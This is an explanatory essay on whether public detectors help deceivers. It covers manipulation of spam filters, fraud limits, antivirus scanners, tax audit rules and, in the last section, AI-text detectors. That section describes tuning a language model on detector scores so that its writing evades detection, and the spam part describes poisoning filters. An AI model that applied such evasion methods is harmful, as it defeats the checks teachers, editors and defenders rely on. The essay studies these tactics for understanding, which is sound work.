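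Two simpler approaches did worse than the robust formula in the researchers' simulations. One was to leave out every behaviour that people can easily change, which also discards useful information. The other was to keep refitting the ordinary formula as people responded, as many companies do. After about four rounds, this performed almost as well as the robust formula, but further rounds made it worse. For intelligence, the error eventually became larger than before any refitting.

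No choice of weights would have protected Colombia's poverty score from manipulation. An official could enter one false answer as easily as another, including answers that a family would have found hard to fake. The government could have made cheating harder by revisiting a random sample of homes, or by taking data entry away from people whose employers were running for office.

In 2003 the government began a second round of interviews with a new questionnaire and a formula that it kept secret, and it restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. These changes may have made mass fraud by officials harder, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the second round too. Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Camacho and Conover needed the formula to recalculate every score and determine that officials had changed the answers, not the final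 scores.

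## Did open spam filters help spammers or their targets?

Spam filters have faced determined deceivers for longer than most other public detectors have. Programmers published the main filtering method, and often the source code, and spammers studied both because every blocked message could mean a lost sale. Most of the tricks spammers found stopped working once the filters learned from newer mail.

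### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

The programmer Paul Graham popularised the method. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, describes first trying to write rules by hand. Flagging every message with the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and 1.2% of his ordinary mail, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch without blocking more ordinary messages. He then wrote a program that learned from about 4,000 messages of each kind. It gave each word a spam probability,

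p = b/(b + 2g),

where b is how often the word occurs per spam message and g is how often it occurs per ordinary message. Doubling g makes the filter less likely to block ordinary mail. A word that occurs 200 times in the 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in the 4,000 ordinary ones gets a probability of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.005), or 0.91. Words found in only one of the two collections get 0.99 or 0.01.

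Graham's filter scores a new message by combining the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5. Suppose a short message has only two words with probabilities far from 0.5, "promotion" (0.99) and "offers" (0.96). These give odds of 99 to 1 and 24 to 1 that the message is spam, which multiply to 2,376 to 1, or 99.96%. The filter blocks anything above 90%, so it blocks this message. If the spammer adds "describe" and "continuation", which both had a probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail, the filter divides the odds by 99 twice. The probability falls to 20% and the message gets through.

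To get past a filter by adding words, a spammer has to know which words to add. The programming term "continuation" often came up in Graham's mail, but adding it would not help a spammer reach a florist who had never received an email containing the word.

### How the method spread

Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, credits two papers from 1998 with using the method before he did. But after the technology site Slashdot featured his essay, programmers wrote many filters based on his ideas. Several open-source filters used this kind of scoring, including SpamBayes, POPFile and SpamAssassin, which combines it with a long list of other rules. Anyone could download these programs and read how they worked, but the download didn't include the word probabilities a filter learned from its owner's mail.

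Graham thought anyone proposing a filter should ask how well spammers would do if they "knew exactly what you were doing". He answered that they would have to make spam look like each recipient's ordinary mail, which is hard to do with a sales pitch.

Graham's results a year later supported him. In August 2002 his filter caught over 99.5% of spam. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reports that spammers had begun writing messages to beat Bayesian filters, but that his own still caught over 99.7%. This is a rare comparison from before and after publication, but it covers only one programmer's mail, and he had worked on improving the filter in the meantime.

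### Adding innocent words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words a spammer must add to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, which treats each word as separate evidence, much as Graham's does. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets the weights of all the words together and missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. Both flagged 10% of legitimate mail as spam, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes.

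The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. The figures for spammers who guess come from the best word list for each filter.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
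| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,000 to 4,300 |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 62,000 to 69,000 |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. In the attacks that tested words against the filter, the spammer found a message that the filter only just blocked, then added one dictionary word at a time and noted which ones got it through. This needs only an account protected by the filter, not the source code. The more accurate filter was easier to beat this way, because it gave some words very large weights.

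Lowd and Meek point out that it is reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A widely used filter is therefore a more valuable target, unless its copies learn different weights.

Lowd and Meek also tested retraining. When spammers could add up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 found by testing, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63 to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After the researchers retrained both filters on mail that included some of the altered spam, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the simulated spammers kept using the old word list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words.

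Open code also exposed mistakes in particular filters. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that POPFile counted a word every time it appeared in a message, while SpamBayes counted it once. If a word is three times as common in ordinary mail as in spam, using it once divides POPFile's odds that the message is spam by 3, but using it ten times divides them by 59,049. A spammer could get through by repeating a single word. Spammers could learn this trick from the article, but POPFile's developers could also learn what to fix.

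### Anticipating the spammer

Retraining responds to an attack after it has begun. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to design a filter that anticipates it. In their model, as in Hardt and colleagues' later one, the spammer makes the changes that get his message past the filter with the least loss to him, if he would gain more than he loses. The filter he is evading is an ordinary naive Bayes one. The filter's owner predicts his changes, and for each incoming message, her new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that he would have turned into it.

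The researchers tested this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 legitimate. The ordinary filter missed 94 unaltered spam messages, but it missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The filter that anticipated these additions missed 93. It also wrongly blocked no legitimate messages, compared with 2 for the ordinary filter. A borderline message with no added words was probably legitimate, since a spammer would have disguised it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the filter that anticipated the substitutions missed 164.

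These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer does not realise the filter has changed. In a longer simulation, both sides kept adapting. Innocent words became suspicious once the spammer had used them, so he dropped them. They then looked innocent again, and he went back to them. The filter's performance swung between two levels but stayed well above that of an ordinary filter.

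### Spelling, pictures and new senders

Spammers also disguised telltale words, for example by writing "vi@gra". This gets past a fixed rule that looks for "Viagra", but it helps only briefly against a filter that learns. Legitimate messages rarely contain "vi@gra", so once the filter has learned the new spelling, it is stronger evidence of spam than the original and makes the messages easier to catch.

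Around 2006, many spammers put the whole sales pitch in an image, which left filters few words to score. Developers added software that reads text in images, and spammers responded by speckling the backgrounds and distorting the letters. But filters could still use a message's headers, which show how it travelled. Graham had expected headers to be harder to disguise than the text, because spammers would have to keep changing the computers they sent from.

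Spammers changed their sending addresses by using botnets, networks of hijacked computers. A large campaign could use hundreds of thousands of machines, so blocking one address achieved little. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, says spammers can also use public blacklists to learn, for free, which of their servers have stopped working. The article proposes feeding spammers false information instead, for example through robot accounts that waste their time by replying to their messages.

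A new address has no good reputation. To build one, its owner has to spend some time sending mail that people want, and a burst of spam can then destroy it. Mail providers can slow down or distrust messages from unknown senders, though this also affects honest people who have just set up a mail server.

### Twitter spammers who had adapted

A spammer's social media account contains evidence that a single email doesn't. Early detectors for Twitter used published features such as how many followers an account has, how often it posts links and how similar its posts are. *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (Yang, Harkreader and Gu, 2013) rebuilt four of these detectors and tested them on 2,060 accounts that had posted malicious links and 20,000 that had not.

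The weakest detector caught 61% of the spammers and the best caught 78%. Yang and colleagues then combined eight existing features with ten new ones. With the same learning method, a detector using only the existing features caught 74% of spammers and flagged 1.3% of other accounts, while one using all eighteen caught 85% and flagged 0.4%.

These figures show what the new features added, but not how much accuracy the old detectors had lost, because the study didn't test any detector on spammers from before they adapted. Its main evidence that spammers adapted is that those the detectors missed had more followers and posts than other spammers. But a detector that uses follower and post counts will tend to miss such accounts even if nobody is trying to evade it.

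The services and software available to spammers are better evidence. Websites sold followers for between half a cent and five cents each, and free software reworded a post into hundreds of versions. An account could also dilute its malicious links with famous quotations. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for features that were harder to fake, such as the account's age and whether the accounts connected to it were also connected to each other, as a person's friends and colleagues often are. A spammer who follows thousands of strangers can buy followers, but he can't easily make the strangers follow one another. He could choose his targets more carefully, but he would then reach fewer victims.

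The new detector was less impressive on 3,500 randomly chosen accounts. It flagged 70, of which 37 posted spam, 25 were suspicious advertisers and 8 were neither. Yang and colleagues count the advertisers as correct flags, which gives a success rate of 89%. They had not counted advertisers as spammers when they built their training data, though, and the rate falls to 53% if only the accounts that posted spam count as correct.

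Later spambots seem to have been good at avoiding removal. Twitter had suspended only 4% of one collection of 4,918 bots that imitated ordinary users, compared with 73% of 3,351 fake followers. But it had also suspended only 9% of one group of 1,000 older, cruder spambots, so lax enforcement may explain part of the difference.

### Where filters get information that spammers lack

When people click "report spam", they give the filter new labeled examples. Spammers can read an open filter's source code, but they can't see these reports, and they can't stop people from making them without making the spam less annoying. Graham wanted every mail program to have a delete-as-spam button for this reason, and he wanted each user to have a separate filter trained on their own mail.

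Giving each user a separate filter makes testing much less useful to spammers. A spammer who opens an account can learn which words help a message get past that account's filter, but not which words would work on a particular stranger's filter. However, most people label too few messages to train a good filter, which is why Lowd and Meek trained shared ones. With a shared filter, a spammer can use what one set of test messages reveals against everybody. A provider can compromise by adjusting a shared filter for each user.

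Spammers can also attack a filter that learns from new mail. If they send messages full of ordinary words and users report those messages, the filter may start to count the words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. In experiments on SpamBayes, such an attack made the filter unusable when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes one defence that gives less weight to words an attacker could easily guess.

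### Messages that pass and still lose money

Spam is cheap to send but earns very little per message. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. They base the revenue figure on the work of computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' operations. In one project, researchers tracked about 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy and counted 28 attempted purchases, totaling about $2,700. At the reported going rate of about $80 per million, hiring someone to send the messages would have cost about $28,000. Only a spammer with a much cheaper way to send mail, such as his own botnet, could have made a profit.

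A spammer profits if

share of messages that pass × sales per message that passes × profit per sale > cost per message sent.

Suppose a spammer pays $80 to send a million messages, and each sale brings in $50. Suppose also that 15 of every million people who receive the message buy something, which was Graham's upper estimate of the response rate. The spammer breaks even if about 11% of his messages pass the filter. If 10% pass, he makes 1.5 sales per million sent and loses $5. He then tones down the pitch, which doubles the share that pass to 20% but cuts the response to 5 buyers per million recipients. He now makes one sale per million sent and loses $30, even though twice as many of his messages get through.

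Graham expected this pressure to drive spammers out of business. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* argues that better filters will instead increase the amount of spam sent. Filters block competing spam, so a message that gets through reaches an emptier inbox and is more likely to get attention. That attracts new spammers until the extra profit is gone. The article notes that spam was increasing, though cheaper botnets could also explain this. Even if the argument is right, people may see less spam while the companies that carry it pay to handle more.

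Open filters did help spammers in one clear way, by letting them test messages before sending them. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *The Underground Economy of Spam*, studied the Cutwail botnet, whose operators could privately run a draft through SpamAssassin and adjust it until it passed. This testing reveals much less about a filter trained on mail the spammer has never seen.

### AI-written spam

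Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of innocent words into plausible sentences. Spammers can now do this for almost nothing. They can also send each recipient a different message, without the clumsy phrases older filters learned to recognise.

In 2025 the security company Barracuda, working with academic researchers, estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam it detected that April. For business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment, the share was 14%. The sample included only messages Barracuda had caught, so it shows that many spammers use AI but not that AI helps more spam get past filters. The estimate also depends on a classifier for AI-written text, and such classifiers make mistakes.

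Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. It has also said that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so a miss rate of 0.1% would let about 15 million through each day. The 99.9% claim doesn't include a false positive rate, and Google can't count missed spam that nobody reports or later identifies.

Rewording a message does not change who sent it or where its links lead. Since 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to prove which domain they come from and to keep the share that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google published this rule in full, but a spammer who knows the limit still has to persuade almost all of his recipients not to report him. A language model helps with that only if the messages deceive people as well as the software. That is a real danger with carefully targeted phishing,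 because a criminal who needs one victim can send too few messages to build up a bad reputation.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how email would have developed if filters had stayed secret. Large providers keep their trained filters private, but they use published methods and have far more data than a small organisation running SpamAssassin, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of secrecy. Spammers can test a secret filter by opening an account and sending messages to it, so publication saved them some of that trouble but was not their only source of feedback.

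Lowd and Meek's strongest attack left the naive Bayes filter blocking about 13% as much spam as before. If publishing the filter caused such a loss and nobody retrained it, it would have to cover roughly eight times as much email to block as much spam in total. If retraining worked as well as it did for them, almost any growth in coverage would be enough. Open filters were free to any school or small company that could install them, but there is no count of how many would otherwise have bought a filter or gone without one.

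## What do fraudsters and malware writers gain from testing against detectors?

Anyone who can see a detector's verdicts can learn from them, even if the detector itself is secret, like banks' fraud models or the formula the American tax agency uses to choose whom to audit. Deceivers gain most when testing is quick and the detector's owner never finds out, as with the private services that malware writers pay to check their files. They gain much less when they lose a stolen card by failing a test, when a verdict takes a year, or when the owner also learns from the tests.

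### Finding a secret threshold

Suppose a bank declines any card payment above a secret limit, and a fraudster knows only that the limit is somewhere between $0 and $1,024. He tries the middle of the range, sees the verdict, and then tries the middle of the half that remains. If the limit is $700, his first five tries go like this:

| Try | Payment | Verdict | The limit must be between |
|---|---|---|---|
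| 1 | $512 | Approved | $512 and $1,024 |
| 2 | $768 | Declined | $512 and $768 |
| 3 | $640 | Approved | $640 and $768 |
| 4 | $704 | Declined | $640 and $704 |
| 5 | $672 | Approved | $672 and $704 |

After ten tries, he knows the limit to within a dollar. Narrowing a range R to a width w takes about log₂(R/w) tries, so narrowing a million-dollar range to one dollar would take only 20.

The search is less attractive if the bank blocks a card whenever it declines a payment, because ten tries will then use up about five stolen cards on average. A fraudster with a single card could start at $50 and go up in steps of $50. He would lose the card on the fifteenth payment and know the limit only to within $50. The bank would also have a record of steadily larger payments on the card.

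The bank can also randomize the limit, for example by drawing a new one between $600 and $800 for each payment. A $700 payment then passes only half the time, and the fraudster does best by staying at $600, which is $100 less per payment than he could take under a fixed limit of $700. But the bank also has to decline some honest payments of less than $700.

Real detectors weigh many features at once, so finding a way past them takes longer. The simulated spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiment needed thousands of test messages to find words that made spam look legitimate to the filter.

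### Private scanners for malware

Antivirus programs run on customers' computers, so the companies that make them can't stop criminals from getting copies. A malware writer could buy dozens of products and test each new file on all of them. Counter-antivirus services run these tests for a fee.

The best-documented counter antivirus service is Scan4You, which Ruslans Bondars ran from at least 2009 until 2016. It had at least thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, and 30,000 or more according to Dark Reading's *'Scan4you' Operator Gets 14-Year Sentence* (2018). One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from American shops. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected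 over 11 million computers and led to more than $500 million in fraud losses. He built Scan4You's checks into the toolkit so its users could test files without visiting the website.

A jury convicted Bondars in 2018, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison after finding a loss of $20.5 billion. That figure doesn't measure how much the testing added, because some of the malware would have worked without it and some customers could have run their own tests. A better measure would be how often antivirus products caught tested malware compared with similar untested malware.

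The antivirus company Trend Micro began investigating Scan4You in 2012 and passed some of its findings to the FBI, but the service stayed open for several more years. American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down another large service, AVCheck, on 27 May 2025. The Netherlands Police, in *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, called it one of the largest of its kind in the world. Neither they nor the American prosecutors said how many users it had.

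AVCheck was closely connected to two "crypting" services, which alter malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to recognise. A criminal could therefore disguise a file, test it and disguise it again. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas alleged in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* that email addresses and other data linked the services to known ransomware groups.

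Antivirus companies could not see customers' tests, but investigators could still learn about the customers. Undercover investigators bought subscriptions, and the Dutch police obtained evidence about users and set up a fake login page to warn them. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (January 2026) reported that Dutch police had arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's airport on suspicion of running AVCheck. The authorities pursued people who sold practice at beating detectors, as they had with the polygraph coaches.

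### Scanners that share every file

Anyone can also check a file on a public service such as VirusTotal, which runs it through many antivirus products. Unlike illicit scanners, though, VirusTotal stores every file, as heise's *Operation Endgame* explains. Legitimate scanners also tell users that they share data about uploads with antivirus companies.

Suppose a malware writer needs 20 attempts to produce a version that no antivirus product flags. If he tests them on a private service, antivirus companies see none of the files until he attacks somebody. If he uses a public scanner, the companies can get all 20, including the one that passed. He may still have time to use that version before they update their products, but he has given them the file they need to detect it.

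Sharing harms honest users much less, unless the file contains something confidential. An office worker who uploads a suspicious attachment is happy for antivirus companies to see it. The arrangement gives honest people free access to dozens of detectors but puts a heavy burden on malware writers who use them, and Spence thought a reliable signal needs this kind of difference.

Thousands of malware writers paid for private scanning services when public scanners were free, which is the strongest evidence that they mind public scanners sharing their files with defenders. Sharing doesn't help defenders if malware writers can test elsewhere. Closing private services may push some of them back to public scanners, but others can run antivirus products on their own machines.

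### Why banks learn more slowly than fraudsters

A fraudster who makes a card payment finds out within seconds whether the bank approved it. The bank may not know that the payment was fraudulent until the cardholder notices it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the usual delay at several days for card payments and at months or years for insurance claims. A cardholder who reads only a monthly statement can easily take weeks to notice. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements, and that investigators have time to look into only a limited number of the detector's alerts.

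Banks respond by retraining their models often, in some designs every day. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a system with two models, one trained on cases that investigators find and the other on complaints, which often arrive much later. The first can adapt to a new trick sooner, but it is trained only on payments that somebody chose to investigate.

When a bank declines a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was honest, because nobody disputes a payment that never went through. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from simple delay, because the model's own decisions affect which outcomes the bank learns. One remedy is to investigate a random sample of cases.

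Checking even a small random sample of approved payments can help a bank notice a new trick sooner. Suppose a gang finds a gap in the bank's model and gets 50 fraudulent payments approved a day, and the bank phones the cardholder after a random 1% of approved payments. The bank has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of reaching at least one victim on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. One phone call is too little data to retrain a model, but investigators can learn from it where to look weeks before the other complaints arrive.

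Criminals who buy stolen card numbers often start with a very small purchase. If it is approved, they know that the card still works and that the bank's model did not block that kind of payment. They then make a larger purchase or sell the number for more. These tests pass through the bank's own systems, whereas malware writers can test a file on a private scanner. If one online shop suddenly takes tiny payments from hundreds of unrelated cards, the bank can block the cards before the large purchases begin. This works only if the bank recognises the payments as tests, and a patient fraudster can make that harder by spreading them over many shops.

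### Ordinary drift and deliberate adaptation

Fraud models lose accuracy as they age. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), a payment-fraud model that nobody updated performed much worse on later transactions than on data from the training period. This decline doesn't show that fraudsters had worked out how the model operated, because payment data can change for other reasons. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), which analysed Belgian card payments from March to May 2015, attributes such change both to cardholders' evolving buying habits and to fraudsters adapting their techniques.

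Researchers call such changes drift. Drift is "real" when the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent changes. It is "virtual" when the mix of payments changes but this chance stays the same, as when more people shop online in December. Deliberate evasion causes real drift because fraud moves to kinds of payments that used to be safe. Innocent changes can cause it too. If honest customers stop buying a type of gift card, the remaining purchases are more likely to be fraudulent, even if fraudsters do nothing new.

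To separate the two, a bank would need a control like the Harvard word list that Cao and colleagues used. For example, it could set a limit of $600 on a random half of its cards and $700 on the rest. Changes in shopping habits would affect both halves equally. If fraudulent payments then piled up just below $600 in one half and just below $700 in the other, the bank would know that fraudsters were learning its limits.

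Some evidence suggests that fraudsters gain from a new method until cases of it have been labeled. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, models that learn from past cases of fraud often beat models that look for unusual payments, and their advantage is especially large against attacks that were already under way when the model was trained.

The delay can also hide how much fraud a model misses. Before the labels arrive, banks can estimate the model's accuracy from its own scores. If the model gives each of 1,000 payments a 2% chance of being fraudulent, the estimate assumes that 20 of them are. But if fraudsters have learned to make payments that score 2%, the true number might be 200. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates typically overstate performance when the relationship between features and fraud has changed. A bank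 that relies on them could therefore be most overconfident just after fraudsters have adapted.

### The secret audit score

Tax evaders get much slower feedback than card fraudsters. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores income tax returns with a formula called the Discriminant Index Function (DIF). A higher score means an audit has more potential to find something. The IRS's *4.2.5 Disclosure of Official Information* (2025), part of its staff manual, bars employees from releasing these scores because they could reveal how the agency selects returns. The ban covers even a score of zero or a blank space after "DIF".

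Most people file one return a year, so a ten-step search like the one for a bank's limit would take ten years. A taxpayer also learns very little from each return, because audits are rare. Snow and Warren, in *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare* (2005), report that the IRS audited fewer than 0.6% of individual returns in 2002. Suppose a false deduction raises the chance of an audit from 0.6% to 5%. A taxpayer who tries it once will still avoid an audit 95% of the time, and will have little idea whether the deduction was risky. A dishonest tax preparer who put it on 1,000 returns could find out, because he would see about 50 audits instead of 6.

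People might also work out the formula from the data behind it. Susan and Philip Long sued for computer tapes from the IRS's surveys of taxpayers, which the agency had used to develop the DIF. In 1981, while the case was in the courts, Congress allowed the IRS to withhold its selection standards, and the data behind them, if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *Long v. IRS* (1984) that judges must decide for themselves whether disclosure would do that harm. The IRS has to prove that it would, but a judge can examine the evidence in private, so an outsider can challenge the secrecy without the court publishing the formula.

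### Does uncertainty deter evasion?

Secrecy might deter fraud as well as prevent people from gaming a formula. Lang and Wambach (2013), in *The fog of fraud*, note that most insurance companies publish little about how they detect fraud. Earlier theorists had advised insurers to commit to an auditing strategy, since credibly announcing thorough checks is a powerful deterrent. Lang and Wambach show that uncertainty can also deter false claims if people are "ambiguity-averse", meaning they dislike not knowing the odds.

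For example, one taxpayer might know that the chance of an audit is 1%, while another knows only that it is between 0 and 2%. If the second taxpayer's best guess is also 1%, standard theory predicts that both will behave the same. But if the second taxpayer dislikes ambiguity, they act as if the chance were higher than 1%, and if they like ambiguity, they act as if it were lower.

Snow and Warren apply this to tax and conclude that uncertainty discourages some people from evading but encourages others. They cite two experiments with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss. About three quarters of participants in one and nearly two thirds in the other disliked ambiguity, while 5% and 9% liked it. The rest were indifferent. These figures support secrecy more strongly than Snow and Warren's cautious conclusion does, but the minority who like ambiguity could have a disproportionate effect if they are also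 the most inclined to evade.

The effect of uncertainty also has to be large to deter anyone who cares only about money. Snow and Warren cite total charges of 1.2 to 1.75 times the unpaid tax when evasion is detected. At the higher rate, evading $1 of tax brings an expected gain of 1 − 1.75p dollars, where p is the chance of detection, so the gain is positive unless p is above 57%. If uncertainty made a 1% chance of detection feel like 5%, it still would not deter someone who did this calculation and didn't mind the risk.

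Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014), in *Do Students Behave Like Real Taxpayers?*, tested whether uncertainty about audits affects tax compliance. The 520 participants (200 students, 200 employees and 120 self-employed taxpayers) earned money by doing a task and then decided how much of it to declare. Hiding the chance of an audit did not change compliance overall, although students did respond to it. Higher fines increased compliance. When the researchers removed all mention of tax, audits and fines from the instructions, average compliance fell by half. Many participants had apparently been following their usual habits of honesty, so uncertainty about audits would explain less of their compliance.

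Participants in these experiments don't know the overall chance of an audit, whereas the IRS publishes its audit rate but hides the formula it uses to choose which returns to examine. Evidence about hiding the rate may not apply to hiding the formula. Publishing the rate can embolden people who had overestimated it, as many taxpayers do. Publishing the formula lets evaders learn which false entries are safe, but also which ones to correct.

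Learning from verdicts can make people more honest if the rule rewards honesty. In laboratory experiments, people often think another audit is less likely just after they have had one, and may evade more tax. But *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) found that compliance rose after an audit when people could learn that reporting more income reduced their risk of being audited.

### A published threshold in Italy

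Italy's nationwide Sector Studies system predicted how much revenue each small business should have, based on details the business supplied. Before the filing deadline, the tax agency released software that calculated this figure. Any business that declared at least that much was exempt from audits under the system, so a business could use the software to find the threshold without risking one of those audits.

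Publishing such a threshold leads some businesses to declare more and others to declare less. If the threshold is €100,000, a business with true revenues of €120,000 that had planned to declare €90,000 declares €100,000 instead to avoid an audit. Another business with the same revenues that had planned to declare €110,000 also declares €100,000, because declaring more brings no further protection. Whether the government gains depends on how many businesses of each kind there are and how much they change their declarations.

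Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, analysed more than 26 million of these files from 2007 to 2016. Many businesses declared revenues just above their thresholds, and this was more common in provinces with more tax evasion. From 2011, a reform gave more protection to businesses that met the requirements and promised closer scrutiny of those that didn't. It reached different industries in different years, so the researchers could compare industries already under the reform with those still waiting.

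Businesses moved towards the threshold from both sides, but the increases outweighed the reductions. Over six years, reported profits were 16.2% higher on average in the industries under the reform. This is good evidence that a stronger incentive to reach a public threshold can raise reported income. It is weaker evidence that publishing thresholds works better than keeping them secret, because the thresholds were already public in every industry. Di Gregorio and colleagues use a theoretical model to conclude that publishing works better. An earlier draft, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), used another model to estimate that businesses declared 6.3 to 7.7% more revenue than they would have with secret thresholds.

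The Italian rule probably worked because each business had its own target. A single national threshold would have been too low to affect large evaders and impossible for many honest small businesses to reach. To meet their targets, evaders also had to declare more income and pay tax on it. By contrast, a fraudster who learns a bank's payment limit can stay below it and repeat the theft with another card.

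### AI in audit selection

The IRS is adding AI to its secret methods. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Congress's spending watchdog, counted 126 active uses of AI at the agency in June 2025, compared with 10 that the IRS had reported in August 2022. The IRS had marked 65 of them as too sensitive to report publicly or as exempt research projects. Most of the 126 were still in development.

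The amounts at stake in tax evasion are large. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, cites an IRS estimate that Americans underreported $542 billion of tax for 2021, a total that includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate evasion.

TIGTA examined AI models that learn from current tax returns instead of the results of past audits. This avoids waiting for audits to finish, but the models get no feedback on whether the returns they flagged had real problems. TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to improve the models. It also found that the IRS had no process for checking whether the models selected better cases than the older methods did.

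Taxpayers could not have discovered this from the verdicts, because each sees only whether the IRS audits their own return. The inspector general found the problem even though the models were unpublished, and blacked out some of their details in the public version of its report.

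## Do public detectors of AI-made text and images produce better fakes?

Anyone can paste an essay into a website that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote it. Teachers and editors use these detectors to catch people who pass off AI-made text as their own, but those people can use the same detectors to test their text first. Researchers have used detectors' scores to train models to write text that evades them, though the text usually gets somewhat worse, and companies now sell "humanising" tools that disguise AI text. But the best current detectors still catch nearly all undisguised text that AI writes from scratch, and some effective ways of disguising text don't require access to a detector.

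### A detector's score as a reward

As with the plagiarism checker, a student can reword an AI-written essay until it passes the detector, but has to start again with the next essay. A developer can instead train the model that writes the essays. The model writes two versions of each of several thousand texts, the detector scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write like the version that scored as more human. After that, the model writes text that evades the detector on the first attempt, and the developer no longer needs to run the detector.

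If one rewording in five gets past the detector, hiding an essay takes five queries on average, so 10,000 queries are enough to hide 2,000 essays. If the developer uses those queries to train a model instead, the model can then write any number of essays without querying the detector. The detector's owner might notice a burst of queries during training, but would see nothing when people used the model.

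Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, showed how cheap this is. Their training maximises

average detector score − β × (distance from the original model),

where the score is higher for text that looks more human, and the distance (the KL divergence) measures how far the model's choice of words has moved. A high β keeps the model writing much as it did before, while a low β lets it pursue the score at any cost. With the lowest β they tried, a model trained against the commercial detector GPTZero evaded it almost completely, but an abstract about brain scans turned into nonsense about lost British battalions in Singapore.

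### What tuning did to the detectors of 2023

Nicks and colleagues tuned Llama-2, a small open model, to continue snippets of web pages. The table shows accuracy indexes for some of the detectors they tested. RoBERTa-large is a free detector that OpenAI built to recognise text from GPT-2, a 2019 model.

| Detector | Before tuning | After tuning against this detector | After tuning against RoBERTa-large |
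|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (open) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| DetectGPT (open) | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Originality (commercial) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Winston (commercial) | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Sapling (commercial) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Originality was the best detector before tuning, and tuning against the free detector reduced Originality's accuracy almost as much as tuning against Originality itself. Nicks and colleagues suggest that this is because the two detectors use similar models. A private detector can therefore lose accuracy because someone else published a similar one. But DetectGPT, which works on a different principle, was unaffected, and GPTZero and Sapling became slightly more accurate.

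In a test on creative writing, the detector Originality caught 89% of stories from an untuned chat model when its threshold was set to flag 1% of human stories. After two hours of tuning the model, Originality caught 32% of its stories, and after a second round, 23%. Collecting enough detector scores for the tuning took fewer than 10,000 queries, which typically cost less than $150 for the commercial detectors.

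The tuned models did not consistently write better. GPT-4 slightly preferred text from a model tuned gently against RoBERTa-large, choosing it over the original model's text 52 to 55% of the time. But when people compared 182 pairs of texts, one from the original model and one from a model tuned against Originality, 61% of their choices favoured the original. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the comparisons used different tuned models. Another tuned model, described in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026), reached high evasion rates by simplifying its language rather than by making it more elaborately human.

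### A style that tuning leaves behind

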